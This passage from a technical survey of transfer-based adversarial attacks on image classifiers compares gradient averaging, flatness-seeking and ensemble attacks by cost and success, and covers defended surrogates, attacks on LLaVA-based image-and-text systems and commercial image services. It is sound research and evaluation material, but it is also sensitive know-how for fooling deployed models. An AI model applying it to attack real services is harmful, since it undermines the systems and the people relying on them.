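Most expensive attacks compute several gradients at each step and average them. Suppose that, at one pixel, the surrogate's gradient is the sum of a part it shares with the target, equal to 0.25, and a random fluctuation with a standard deviation of 1 that changes from one nearby point to the next. Averaging over N independent points divides the standard deviation by √N. If the fluctuation follows a normal distribution, the averaged gradient has the right sign with these probabilities:

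| Gradients averaged | Probability of the right sign |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 69% |
| 20 | 87% |
| 100 | 99% |

The first three extra gradients add an average of three points each, while the 80 between 20 and 100 add an average of only 0.15. Averaging therefore has diminishing returns even when it works perfectly. It can't work perfectly on a real network, because some of the gradient is specific to the surrogate but the same at all nearby points, so sampling around the image won't remove it. Using other surrogates can help with that part, because it differs from one surrogate to another.

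VMI-FGSM is the standard attack that samples nearby points. It computes what its inventors call the gradient variance,

V(x) = (average gradient at random points near x) − ∇J(x),

and adds it to the gradient before the momentum update. In the formula that Wang and colleagues print, the gradient and the variance belong to the same image, so ∇J(x) cancels and only the average over the neighbours remains. Suya and colleagues describe the attack as using the variance of previous gradients, in which case the cancellation is only approximate. Either way, the method is close to plain averaging over noisy copies. With 20 neighbours and ten steps it needs 200 gradient computations, or 210 including those at the image itself.

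Input transformations such as diverse inputs (DI) can use one or many transformed copies of the input per step. An attack on an ensemble needs one gradient from each surrogate it uses in a step.

### Searching for flat regions of the loss

A second group of attacks searches for an adversarial example whose neighbours also have a high loss, because examples on broad loss peaks should transfer better than those on narrow ones.

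Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) expresses this as a contest between two searches:

maximise over x′ the minimum of J(x′ + n, y) over all small n.

RAP's inner search looks for the shift n that lowers the loss most, and an outer step then changes the image to raise the loss at that point. Each such outer step requires a complete inner search. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024) ran RAP for 400 outer steps, with ten inner steps in each of the last 300. They count 3,100 gradient computations per image (100 + 300 · 10). Including the outer gradient in each of the last 300 steps would make it 3,400.

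Penalising gradient norm (PGN), the attack from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), subtracts a penalty for steep slopes near the image:

maximise J(x′, y) − λ · ‖∇J(xᵢ, y)‖₂,

where xᵢ is a random point near x′. To follow this objective uphill, the attacker needs the gradient of a gradient's length, which involves the matrix of second derivatives. For an image with 268,203 values, that matrix has about 72 billion entries. PGN avoids it by comparing the gradients at two points. Let v be the gradient's direction at xᵢ, scaled to length 1, and let h be a small distance. Then

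gradient of the penalty ≈ (λ/h) · (∇J(xᵢ) − ∇J(xᵢ − hv)).

If the attack also takes the ordinary gradient at xᵢ and writes δ for λ/h, the whole update direction becomes

(1 − δ) · ∇J(xᵢ) + δ · ∇J(xᵢ − hv).

The penalty thus becomes a weighted average of the gradient at a random point and the gradient slightly downhill from it. With the usual δ = 0.5, the two gradients have equal weight. The attack computes both gradients at 20 points in each of ten steps, for a total of 400 gradient computations.

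Qiu and colleagues aimed for the same effect with half the computation. Their attack samples 20 points near the image and maximises the average loss minus λ times its standard deviation. Before computing each gradient, it moves the sampled point slightly in a direction that lowers the loss, so that the attack works on unfavourable points, as RAP does. Finding this direction would normally take another gradient, but Qiu and colleagues estimate it from gradients computed in earlier steps, so the total stays at 200 gradients. The 2026 benchmark lists this attack as MEF, for maximin expected flatness.

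The downhill moves probably matter more than the penalty. Qiu and colleagues set λ to α/T, which is about 0.0006 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. With 20 samples, a penalty that small changes the weight of each sample's gradient by at most 0.3%.

They also tested the link between flatness and transfer, using nine attacks and 100 images. For each finished example, they measured how much the surrogate's loss varied among random points around it. The less it varied, the better the attack transferred. They report rank correlations of −0.92 on ResNet-50 and −1 on Inception v3, but recalculating them from the printed values gives −0.88 and −0.95. This doesn't prove that flatness causes transfer, because there were only nine attacks and they differed in many other ways.

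RAP is an exception. On ResNet-50, the loss around its examples was almost as flat as around MEF's and flatter than around PGN's by both of the paper's measures, though only barely by one. Yet RAP's examples transferred 79.6% of the time in that test, against 89.4% for PGN's and 94.0% for MEF's. Niu and colleagues note that an attack has to keep the loss high as well as flat, and that doing both is difficult.

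### More computation and more transfer

The following table lists the computing cost of these attacks alongside two sets of results. Qiu and colleagues report the costs for the originally recommended settings. Their transfer rates, averaged here over six undefended targets, are for attacks that used Inception v3 as the surrogate. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and included it in the published averages, so the last column excludes it.

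| Attack | Gradient computations per image | Transfer rate in Qiu and colleagues | Printed benchmark average | Benchmark average over 12 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 52.2% | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | 200 | 70.9% | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| MEF | 200 | 89.3% | 77.5% | 75.7% |
| PGN | 400 | 86.7% | 70.6% | 68.2% |
| RAP | 2,500 | 77.5% | 53.6% | 49.8% |

Going from 10 to 200 gradient computations clearly improved transfer in both studies. Above 200, the number of computations is almost unrelated to the transfer rate. RAP uses by far the most computations of any attack in the table but ranks third out of five in each set of results. MEF uses at most a twelfth as many as RAP, and its transfer rate was 12 points higher in one study and 26 points higher in the other.

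The benchmark's rates may not correspond to the amounts of computation in the table. Wang and colleagues set ten steps as the default for untargeted attacks and leave the details of each attack to their code, so their version of RAP may have used much less computation. Qiu and colleagues avoided this problem by counting the gradients for their own runs, but they were testing their own method. Their comparison is more credible because the four computationally intensive attacks rank in the same order in the benchmark, which other researchers ran on a different surrogate.

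A small change to an attack that needs little computation can help as much as a large increase in computation. In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, PI-FGSM, the momentum attack that computes each gradient at a point further along the previous one, averaged 65.8% with ten gradient computations. VMI-FGSM used 200 and averaged five points more. EMI-FGSM, which averages gradients at several points along the previous direction, also used 200 and reached 79.4%. So even when the number of gradients is fixed, it matters a great deal where the attack computes them.

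### Comparisons with equal numbers of gradients

If a new attack averages 20 gradients per step and the older attack uses one, the averaging alone may explain a higher transfer rate. Zhao and colleagues found a clear example when they compared DI with variance tuning (VT), the sampling method in VMI-FGSM, in transfer from Inception v3 to ResNet-50. They used VT without momentum.

| Attack | Copies per step | Transfer rate |
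|---|---|---|
| DI | 1 | 65.38% |
| VT | 20 | 68.62% |
| DI | 20 | 76.46% |

DI is eight points ahead of VT when both attacks use 20 copies, although VT is three points ahead when each uses its customary number. All five input transformations in the study improved with more copies. The best two at every number tested were translation (TI) and DI, which is the oldest of the five.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that DI does best because it varies the input most. They measured how much each transformation changed the logit of the model's top prediction, and got 0.23 for DI, 0.0017 for TI and 0.00009 for VT's random noise. If a transformation hardly changes what the network computes, its copies give nearly identical gradients, and averaging them adds little. In that case, the earlier example's assumption that samples are independent is badly wrong.

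The 2026 benchmark contains a similar reversal, although Wang and colleagues don't present it in terms of computation. Admix, which blends in small portions of other images and averages over several copies, reached 53.0% over the 12 targets, compared with 45.6% for DI with one copy. DEM, a version of DI that averages over several copies with different resizing factors, reached 65.5%.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested the point more directly in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, using ten surrogates and 5,000 images. They examined three attacks that average gradients over altered inputs: VT, IR (which penalises interactions between parts of the perturbation) and TAIG (which follows gradients integrated along a path). For each, they built a simple baseline that alters the input in the same way and averages the same number of gradients per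 step, but omits the attack's supposed innovation. VT's baseline, for example, just averages gradients over copies of the input with random noise added.

All three baselines transferred better on average than the attacks they imitated. Li and colleagues conclude that altering and averaging are probably the effective part of these methods. The algebra of VT supports this conclusion, because adding the variance to the gradient leaves little except the average over noisy copies.

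Their benchmark also shows that attacks can transfer much more often without computing more gradients. Every attack in this test took 100 steps of 1/255 with ε = 8/255 and computed one gradient per step. Plain I-FGSM transferred 8.4% of the time, averaged over all surrogates and targets. The best combination of techniques transferred 57.6% of the time. It added random noise, dropped random patches of the perturbation, resized and shifted the image, and used PI-FGSM's momentum.

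Li and colleagues picked this combination after trying many, which slightly inflates its result, but that can't account for a gap of 49 points. Random changes at each step, together with momentum, have much the same effect as averaging over copies, because momentum's running total collects gradients from many altered versions of the image, one per step instead of 20 at once. But more kinds of alteration weren't always better. Adding pixel scaling or Admix to the best combination lowered its transfer rate by one or two points.

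No experiment here compares different ways of spending the same computing budget, such as 200 steps with one altered copy per step against ten steps with 20 copies per step. Zhao and colleagues varied either the number of steps or the number of copies while holding the other fixed. Someone designing an attack for a fixed budget would want that comparison for the surrogate and transformation they plan to use.

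Some attacks require most of their computation before the first image is attacked. A trained generator needs only one forward pass per image, but the attacker has to train it first. If training takes one gradient for each of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, it uses about as many gradients as attacking 12,800 images with 100 gradients each. An attacker with fewer images would therefore need less computation to attack them individually. The individual attacks were also more effective in Li and colleagues' tests. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the combined 100-step attack transferred 68.9% of the time, compared with 47.1% for the best generator.

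### Comparisons with equal running time

Suya and colleagues compared attacks by time instead of iterations. They gave every attack 30 minutes for each batch of five images, using an ensemble of four surrogates on a graphics card with 11 GB of memory. At that rate, one attack takes ten hours for their 100 test images.

The ranking of two targeted attacks on DenseNet-201 depended on whether they were compared after the same number of steps or the same running time. SMI-FGSM averages gradient information from different regions of the image, while MIDI-FGSM combines momentum with diverse inputs. After the same number of steps, up to 100, MIDI-FGSM was slightly behind. But it ran almost twice as fast, so it was ahead when both attacks had the same amount of time.

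Here too, comparing the attacks by time instead of steps widened the gap: MIDI-FGSM and Admix-FGSM looked similar after equal numbers of steps, but MIDI-FGSM had a larger lead when measured by time. With enough steps, its success rate rose from under 20% to almost 80%, in less time than Admix-FGSM took for 40 steps. The rate then fluctuated between 70% and 80%, a range wide enough to hide a small difference between two attacks. With 100 images, each image counts for one percentage point.

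Longer runs may have done better partly because they used more of the perturbation budget. Suya and colleagues give the usual step size as ε/T, with T = 40 for targeted attacks. If they kept this step size in the longer runs, the extra steps would have allowed more pixels to change by the full ε. A slow attack would then have had a disadvantage that a larger step size could have removed.

Attacks that need the same number of gradient computations can have very different running times. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran the same ten-step momentum attack on several groups of four surrogates, which requires 40 gradient computations per image for each group. For 1,000 images, the attack took 1.8 minutes with ResNets, 2.6 with VGGs, 3.1 with DenseNets and 6.4 with dual path networks. Peak memory rose from 7.3 GB for the ResNets to 21.9 GB for the dual path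 networks.

Running time also depends on how much of an attack's work can be done in parallel. Twenty copies of an image can go through a network together if they fit in memory, but 20 steps have to run one after another because each starts from the result of the last. An attack with a high c can therefore be faster on a large graphics card than you would expect from its gradient count, but it can lose that advantage on a small one.

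Suya and colleagues chose running time because the components of different attacks run at different speeds on different hardware, though they accept that counting gradients also has merits. Running time is specific to one implementation on one machine, so readers with other equipment can't use it to predict how the attacks would rank on theirs. A gradient count doesn't depend on the machine, but it leaves out differences between networks and any work other than computing gradients. Papers that report both measures, along with memory use, let readers adapt the results to their own setup.

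Even 6.4 minutes for 1,000 images is about 0.4 seconds each, so someone attacking a single image can use any method in this section and has little reason to choose a weaker one because it is faster. Computing time matters more to a researcher who tests many defences on thousands of images, or who trains a model on transferred examples and constantly needs new ones.

### A different set of surrogates at every step

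Using more surrogates usually improves transfer, but in an ordinary ensemble attack the computation per step grows in proportion to their number. Yang and colleagues point out that the surrogates can change from step to step. Their selective ensemble attack (SEA) picks four of 20 pretrained models at random at each step, averages their logits and follows the resulting gradient.

Each model has a probability of 0.8 of being left out of a given step, and 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of being left out of all ten. A ten-step run therefore uses about 18 of the 20 models on average, although each step uses only four. Momentum carries earlier models' gradients forward, so later steps still depend on models that the attack is no longer evaluating. LGV, which attacks a different saved version of one network at each step, relies on the same idea.

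Yang and colleagues combined SEA with eight transfer attacks and tested the resulting adversarial examples on eight target models, four of which had defenses. The table compares SEA with an ensemble of four fixed models and an ensemble that uses all 20 models at every step.

| Attack | 4 fixed models | 4 chosen at each step | All 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 72.6% | 88.4% | 93.2% |
| DI | 86.5% | 90.6% | 96.8% |
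| VT | 85.9% | 91.9% | 96.4% |
| PGN | 92.9% | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| Average of all 8 attacks | 82.4% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| Relative cost | 1 | 1 | 5 |

On average, changing the models at each step gave two-thirds of the benefit of using all 20, without computing more gradients. The gain was largest for MI-FGSM, which does the least averaging of its own. PGN with four fixed models did only 4.5 points better than MI-FGSM with SEA, though it needs 1,600 gradient computations per image instead of 40.

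With only two models per step and no model used twice in the run, SEA reached a success rate of 85.5%. This took 20 gradient computations, half as many as MI-FGSM with four fixed models, which reached 72.6%. When Yang and colleagues allowed models to repeat, SEA's rate fell to 83.5%. A more elaborate method of choosing the models did no better than choosing them at random.

A smaller experiment separates the two effects. With three fixed models, MI-FGSM averaged 30.8% on four defended targets. Choosing three out of four models at each step raised this to 35.1%. Using all four at every step, which takes a third more computation, gave 35.2%. Nearly all of the benefit of the fourth model came from including it at some point in the run.

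SEA also did well against ensemble methods that combine a fixed set of surrogates more cleverly. These are the MI-FGSM results, with times for 1,000 images:

| Method | Average transfer rate | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWA | 73.2% | 9.1 min | 20.1 GB |
| AdaEA | 73.8% | 88.7 min | 19.1 GB |
| SVRE | 79.8% | 36.8 min | 15.5 GB |
| SMER | 80.4% | 92.9 min | 21.9 GB |
| SEA | 88.4% | 5.9 min | 14.1 GB |

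The resources weren't equal in every respect, because SEA drew on 20 models while the other four methods used the same four throughout. The result shows that access to more models helped more than a better way of combining four. The approaches can also be used together, and Yang and colleagues found that SEA improved the other methods. An attacker needs the 20 models, which are easy to get for ImageNet photographs but may be impossible to get for a specialised task. Going from 4 to 20 available models helped a lot, and going from 20 to 40 helped less.

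SEA also saved time in targeted attacks. Over 100 steps with momentum, DI and TI, an ensemble of three fixed models took 38.5 minutes and averaged a 22.1% success rate against four adversarially trained targets. SEA, using two of four models per step, took 25.7 minutes and averaged 30.4%.

### Trading local computation for queries

An attacker who can query the target can measure the value of computation on surrogates by the number of queries it saves. Square Attack, a query-based method that doesn't need a surrogate, tries random changes to the image and keeps those that bring the target's scores closer to a mistake. ODS-RGF uses surrogates to choose which directions to try, and was presented as an improvement because it needs fewer queries.

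Suya and colleagues combined Square Attack with the same four surrogates in a method they call Hybrid-Square. They first used the surrogates to make transfer examples, then ran Square Attack only on the images whose examples had failed.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | 100% | 117 |

If r is the transfer rate, each image needs one query to check the transferred example, and a fraction 1 − r needs the full attack as well. When the remaining images are no harder than average, the expected number of queries is about

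1 + (1 − r) · 2,317.

This gives 1,160 queries at a transfer rate of 50%, 464 at 80% and 117 at 95%. Judging by the reported average, about 95% of the images probably needed no search, or somewhat more if the failures were the harder images. By the same formula, each extra percentage point of transfer saves about 23 queries per image. An attacker who pays for queries, or who risks being noticed by sending too many, can justify a few hundred more gradient computations for even a small improvement in transfer.

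An attacker can also use more queries to save local computation. Suya and colleagues compared two query attacks that use only the target's predicted label. BayesOpt, which chooses each query using a statistical model of the search, succeeded more often when queries were few, while RayS, which does much less local computation to choose its queries, succeeded more often in the same running time. An attacker who can freely query an encrypted copy of the target on their own machine would choose RayS.

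## Differences between datasets, surrogates and targets

Most of the experiments described so far attack ImageNet classifiers, use an undefended convolutional network as the surrogate and allow a budget of 16/255. Success rates can change a great deal with smaller images, a robust surrogate or a different kind of target, and sometimes a different attack works best.

### Image size and number of classes

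The standard datasets differ in several ways at once. In the table, the L2 column gives the largest L2 norm a perturbation can have within the usual L∞ budget. The last column gives the chance that an attack would hit the chosen class if it pushed the target model into a random wrong class.

| Dataset | Values per image | Classes | Usual L∞ budget | Largest L2 length | Chance of the chosen class |
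|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 8/255 | 1.7 | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 100 | 8/255 | 1.7 | 1% |
| ImageNet, robustness tests | 150,528 | 1,000 | 4/255 | 6.1 | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, transfer research | 150,528 | 1,000 | 16/255 | 24.3 | 0.1% |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have images of the same size, so comparing them comes close to isolating the number of classes. Zhang and colleagues ran MI-FGSM on a ResNet-50 for each dataset and tested the examples on four other networks:

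| Dataset and goal | Loss | ResNet-20 | ResNet-56 | VGG-19 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Cross-entropy | 99.5% | 99.4% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-100, untargeted | Cross-entropy | 95.1% | 96.3% | 93.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Cross-entropy | 93.4% | 93.2% | 87.8% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Po+Trip | 71.1% | 68.7% | 69.0% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Relative cross-entropy | 94.6% | 94.3% | 89.8% | 98.0% |
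| CIFAR-100, targeted | Cross-entropy | 11.4% | 16.2% | 13.6% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-100, targeted | Po+Trip | 10.4% | 13.6% | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| CIFAR-100, targeted | Relative cross-entropy | 22.2% | 27.5% | 17.7% | 20.7% |

Going from 10 to 100 classes lowered the untargeted attack's success rate by three to five points and the targeted attack's by 74 to 82. A wrong prediction is more likely to match the target by chance when there are only 10 classes, but this explains only about ten points of the targeted drop. CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training images per class, so two networks trained on it may learn less similar features for a given class.

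The choice of loss matters more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Relative cross-entropy nearly doubled the targeted success rate on ResNet-20 for CIFAR-100 but added only about one point for CIFAR-10. Po+Trip did worse than cross-entropy on all eight pairs of models, although it had done clearly better on ImageNet when attacks were transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121.

The untargeted rates are almost the same on the two datasets, but the true class's rank differs. After the cross-entropy attack, ResNet-20 ranked the true class 6.2 out of 10 on average on CIFAR-10 and 24.3 out of 100 on CIFAR-100. Random ranks below first place would average 6 and 51. On CIFAR-100, the attack therefore usually changed the top label but left the true class fairly high in the ranking. The perturbation budget may also have been larger than usual, because the general limit in these experiments is 16/255,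 twice the usual limit for CIFAR.

The dataset can also change how attacks rank. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* ran nine attacks with perturbation budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. With undefended surrogates and targets, AutoAttack, which is mainly a white-box test, came second on CIFAR-10 with an average error of 96.6%. On ImageNet it came seventh with 51.2%, about 20 points behind Admix. The four best attacks on CIFAR-10 were within three points of each other, so it hardly distinguishes between good transfer attacks. But the surrogates also differed between the two tests, so the dataset may not be the only cause.

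### Classifiers built on hand-made features

Every target so far has been a neural network. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, transferred adversarial CIFAR-10 examples to classifiers that use histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). HOG divides a grey image into small cells and records how strongly brightness changes in each of a few directions. One might expect this coarse summary of edges to filter out an adversarial pattern.

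Hsain and colleagues enlarged the images to 64 × 64 pixels and attacked a VGG-16 surrogate with FGSM and with PGD, which took ten steps of 2/255, using budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. FGSM lowered accuracy more than PGD in all 32 combinations of four classical classifiers and eight HOG set-ups. FGSM also lowered accuracy more on AlexNet, a neural network, to 77% compared with 83% for PGD. On the surrogate itself, PGD was far stronger, lowering accuracy to about 1% compared with 18% for FGSM.

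These are the accuracies for the basic HOG set-up with ε = 4/255. A support vector machine (SVM) separates classes with a boundary that is flat in a linear SVM and can curve in a kernel SVM.

| Classifier | Unaltered training images | FGSM | PGD | Unaltered images left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 54.3% | 30.4% | 37.0% | 26.9% |
| Decision tree | 35.2% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 23.4% |
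| Linear SVM | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.5% | 41.3% |
| Kernel SVM | 74.3% | 31.0% | 43.2% | 33.4% |

The last column matters because Hsain and colleagues attacked the same images on which they had trained the classifiers. The kernel SVM had memorised many of them. FGSM reduced its accuracy to 31.0%, but its accuracy on unaltered images outside the training set was only 33.4%. Most of the drop could therefore have occurred because the altered images no longer matched the memorised ones, which any large enough change might cause. The linear SVM had memorised almost nothing, so its result is the most informative, and FGSM still beat PGD by about five points.

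PGD's steps add up to 20/255, between 2.5 and 5 times the budget, so too little movement is not the obvious explanation here. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD exploits high-level features of the VGG network that HOG discards, while FGSM disturbs the edges directly. FGSM also makes the longest perturbation the budget allows, and they didn't compare the attacks at equal length.

They call the result a reversal of the usual order, but PGD's usual lead is in white-box attacks, not in transfer.

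The reported average cosine similarity of 0.83 between original and altered images is hard to reconcile with the stated budget of 8/255. Changing each pixel by at most eight brightness levels would leave an ordinary photograph with a similarity above 0.99, so either the perturbations were larger than stated or the similarity was not computed on plain pixel values.

### Convolutional networks, transformers and defences

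The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares targets using the same ResNet-50 surrogate, perturbation limit (ε = 16/255) and ImageNet photographs. The table averages their untargeted results over three convolutional targets and four vision transformers, and lists three of the five defences separately. Randomised smoothing classifies noisy copies of the image, and DiffPure cleans the image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

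| Attack | Convolutional | Transformers | HGD | Randomised smoothing | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45.2% | 16.0% | 8.8% | 26.8% | 15.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 49.6% | 22.8% | 17.9% | 27.4% | 13.3% |
| Translation invariance (TI) | 47.9% | 18.5% | 25.4% | 32.5% | 32.3% |
| Diverse inputs (DI) | 64.8% | 40.5% | 42.0% | 28.8% | 19.9% |
| Patch-wise PI-FGSM | 64.0% | 19.8% | 35.3% | 35.0% | 38.3% |
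| VMI-FGSM | 65.0% | 46.7% | 47.5% | 30.5% | 22.9% |
| P2FA | 93.2% | 69.5% | 66.3% | 32.2% | 22.2% |
| MEF | 93.6% | 81.6% | 86.7% | 41.2% | 44.3% |
| OPS | 98.7% | 94.8% | 98.1% | 69.4% | 88.9% |

Two attacks can have similar success rates on convolutional networks but very different ones on other targets. Patch-wise PI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM are one point apart on convolutional targets, but VMI-FGSM leads by 27 points on transformers. P2FA, which attacks the surrogate's internal features, matches MEF on convolutional targets but trails it by 12 points on transformers and has only half MEF's success rate on DiffPure. Success rates also vary between transformers. MEF fooled Visformer 88.7% of the time and the plain ViT 68.4%.

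The ranking of attacks changes on some defences. DI is well ahead of TI on every undefended target, but TI does better against randomised smoothing and DiffPure. Patch-wise PI-FGSM also overtakes VMI-FGSM on these two defences. TI smooths its gradients, and PI-FGSM spreads any change that exceeds the budget to neighbouring pixels, so both probably produce coarser patterns. Both defences add noise to the image, which would disrupt a fine pattern more than a coarse one. This may explain the reversals, but the benchmark doesn't test it.

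The noise-removing network HGD behaves more like an undefended target, and DI and VMI-FGSM keep their leads against it. An average over all defences would hide this difference. It would also hide that one-step FGSM beats MI-FGSM on DiffPure, though only by 2.5 points.

OPS is the best of the benchmark's input-transformation and gradient-based attacks on every target, so the strongest attack doesn't always depend on the target. However, all of these attacks use an undefended surrogate. An attacker who expects a defended target can choose a defended surrogate instead.

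### Adversarially trained surrogates

*Defense That Attacks* compared adversarially trained surrogates with ordinary ones. It used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. The attack, run at ε = 16/255, was momentum integrated gradients (MIG), which averages gradients along a path from a black image to the current one.

Defended surrogates did better on average against both defended and undefended targets. The defended version of a surrogate did better than the undefended version in all 32 comparisons on defended targets and in 27 on undefended targets. Most of the exceptions were pairs of closely related networks, such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201, which already learn similar features from ordinary training.

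The nine-attack study in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security* reached a different conclusion about undefended targets. The table shows the accuracy lost to the attack, in percentage points. For the nine-attack study, the figures are means over all attacks, and the defended surrogate is the one with median robustness.

| Study and budget | Undefended surrogate, undefended target | Defended surrogate, undefended target | Undefended surrogate, defended target | Defended surrogate, defended target |
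|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Defense That Attacks*, ImageNet, 16/255 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 16.2 | 51.2 |
| Nine-attack study, ImageNet, 4/255 | 33.2 | 8.2 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| Nine-attack study, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.4 | 20.9 | 2.5 | 9.0 |

In both studies, a defended surrogate worked better than an undefended one against a defended target. Against an undefended target, the defended surrogate was slightly better in *Defense That Attacks* but far worse in the nine-attack study.

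A likely reason is the size of the budget relative to the surrogate's robustness. *Defense That Attacks* trained its models against perturbations of only 2/255 and then attacked them with 16/255. A 20-step PGD attack of 4/255 already reduced the four defended surrogates to between 7% and 14% accuracy, so a budget four times as large should have fooled them on nearly every image. The nine-attack study took its defended models from RobustBench, a public collection of much more robust models, and used the same budget as RobustBench's own evaluation. At that budget, the attack fails on many images when the surrogate is robust, so it may find only weak perturbations to transfer.

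The LGV results support this reading, because LGV's extra training probably removes much of the surrogate's robustness. With the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, LGV lowered the accuracy of undefended targets by 89.5 points, almost as much as the 92.5 points with an undefended surrogate. No other attack using the most robust surrogate lowered their accuracy by more than 27 points.

The nine-attack study found that a surrogate's robustness doesn't predict transfer, but all the surrogates and targets in that test were defended. Some adversarial training could therefore matter a great deal even if further robustness adds no consistent benefit. The results also don't rule out an optimum at some moderate level of robustness.

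The choice of surrogate also changes which attack is best. Against defended CIFAR-10 targets, OPS was the strongest attack when the surrogate was undefended, lowering accuracy by 4.6 points, compared with 1.6 for AutoAttack. With the median defended surrogate, the strongest was VNI-FGSM, which combines variance tuning with a look-ahead step. It lowered accuracy by 17.2 points, compared with 12.8 for AutoAttack and 10.1 for OPS. Someone who tests a defended model only with undefended surrogates could therefore underestimate the threat and pick the wrong attack.

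### Smaller budgets and targeted goals

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* argues that the usual test, an untargeted attack with ε = 16/255, overstates how much two models have in common. Such a large change may damage the image enough to confuse many models, even if they share no particular weakness. The study attacked an undefended ResNet-50 and tested 500 images, all classified correctly beforehand, on ConvNeXt-B (a modern convolutional network) and two transformers. The average transfer rates were:

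| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| P2FA | 30.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

Reducing the budget to a quarter cut OPS's rate to a fifth, but OPS still ranked first in every column. So the ranking of attacks changed less than their rates did, at least at the top.

General damage to the image can't explain all of the high rates, because PGD had the same L∞ limit of 16/255 and fooled these targets only 6.2% of the time. Its perturbations were probably somewhat shorter, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the 66-point gap. Changing the surrogate demonstrates the problem better. Plain PGD on a robust Swin transformer fooled four undefended targets 78.5% of the time under the same limit, which is more than OPS achieved from the ordinary ResNet-50. A high rate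 at 16/255 may therefore be due more to the surrogate than to the attack.

The targeted column is weaker evidence. According to the study's settings, both targeted and untargeted attacks on classifiers ran for ten steps, far fewer than targeted transfer usually needs. In the targeted test, MEF fooled its own surrogate only 61.8% of the time, and P2FA 64.4%. Longer attacks might have narrowed the gap between targeted and untargeted results.

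A shared architecture also helps little when the perturbation budget is small. With ε = 4/255, PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust one 0.4% of the time, and examples made on the robust model fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. Among robust classifiers of different architectures, the average rate was 5.8% for PGD and 5.9% for OPS.

The surrogate success rate is an especially poor guide for robust models. OPS fooled the robust ConvNeXt-B surrogate on only 4.4% of images, but the same examples fooled the robust ResNet-50 on 8.8% and the robust ViT on 9.6%. Some examples that failed against the surrogate therefore still fooled these less robust targets.

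The evidence for matching the surrogate to the target is clearest for defences that clean the image. With ε = 4/255, PGD computed on the surrogate classifier alone succeeded about 16% of the time on average against eight such defences, including DiffPure. The study then put a simple diffusion-based cleaner in front of the classifier and ran PGD through both, with 40 steps and five random passes per step. This raised the average to about 80%, and success against DiffPure from 6.0% to 63.6%.

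In this experiment, the surrogate and the target used the same classifier and differed only in the cleaning method. A real attacker would usually have to guess the classifier too, so the rates would be lower. Still, most of these defences looked safe against plain PGD, which used the same classifier and budget.

### Image-and-text models

The same study tested systems that answer questions about images. Each combined the language model LLaVA-1.5-7B with one of four image encoders, which convert an image into a form the language model can use. CLIP was the ordinary encoder, and the other three were adversarially trained. The attack took 100 steps of 1/255 with ε = 4/255 and succeeded if the system no longer gave the right answer. The diagonal shows the white-box results.

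| Surrogate encoder | CLIP | FARE | TeCoA | SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 2.2% | 13.8% | 7.0% | 11.6% |
| TeCoA | 0.8% | 6.4% | 13.8% | 6.2% |
| SimCLIP | 2.4% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 12.8% |

Adversarial examples made on CLIP almost never fooled a system with a robust encoder, while those made on one robust encoder fooled systems with another more often. Transfer from FARE to SimCLIP succeeded 11.6% of the time, which is low but close to the 12.8% that a white-box attack achieved on SimCLIP.

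Robust encoders were poor surrogates for CLIP, with an average rate of 1.8%. This agrees with the nine-attack study's results for small budgets, but not with the advantage that robust surrogates showed at 16/255. All four systems used the same language model, so these figures don't show how well an attack would transfer to an entirely different image-and-text model.

### Commercial image services

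*Transfer Attacks Revisited* tested a harder setting, in which the attacker knows neither the training data nor the architecture. The targets were image services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. The surrogates were networks trained on about 5,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes. The study made 36,000 adversarial examples each for object recognition and gender classification.

Commercial services return several labels from their own vocabularies, so the study first mapped those labels to the ten classes by hand. It then measured a misclassification rate, the share of examples whose true class was missing from the confident labels, and a matching rate, the share for which the surrogate's wrong class was among them. The matching rate is therefore closer to a targeted success rate.

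A regression separated the effect of the attack from the effects of the service and the surrogate's training. The table shows the results for object recognition with ResNet surrogates, in percentage points relative to an attack that uses one perturbation for all images. LLC attacks push the image towards the class to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability.

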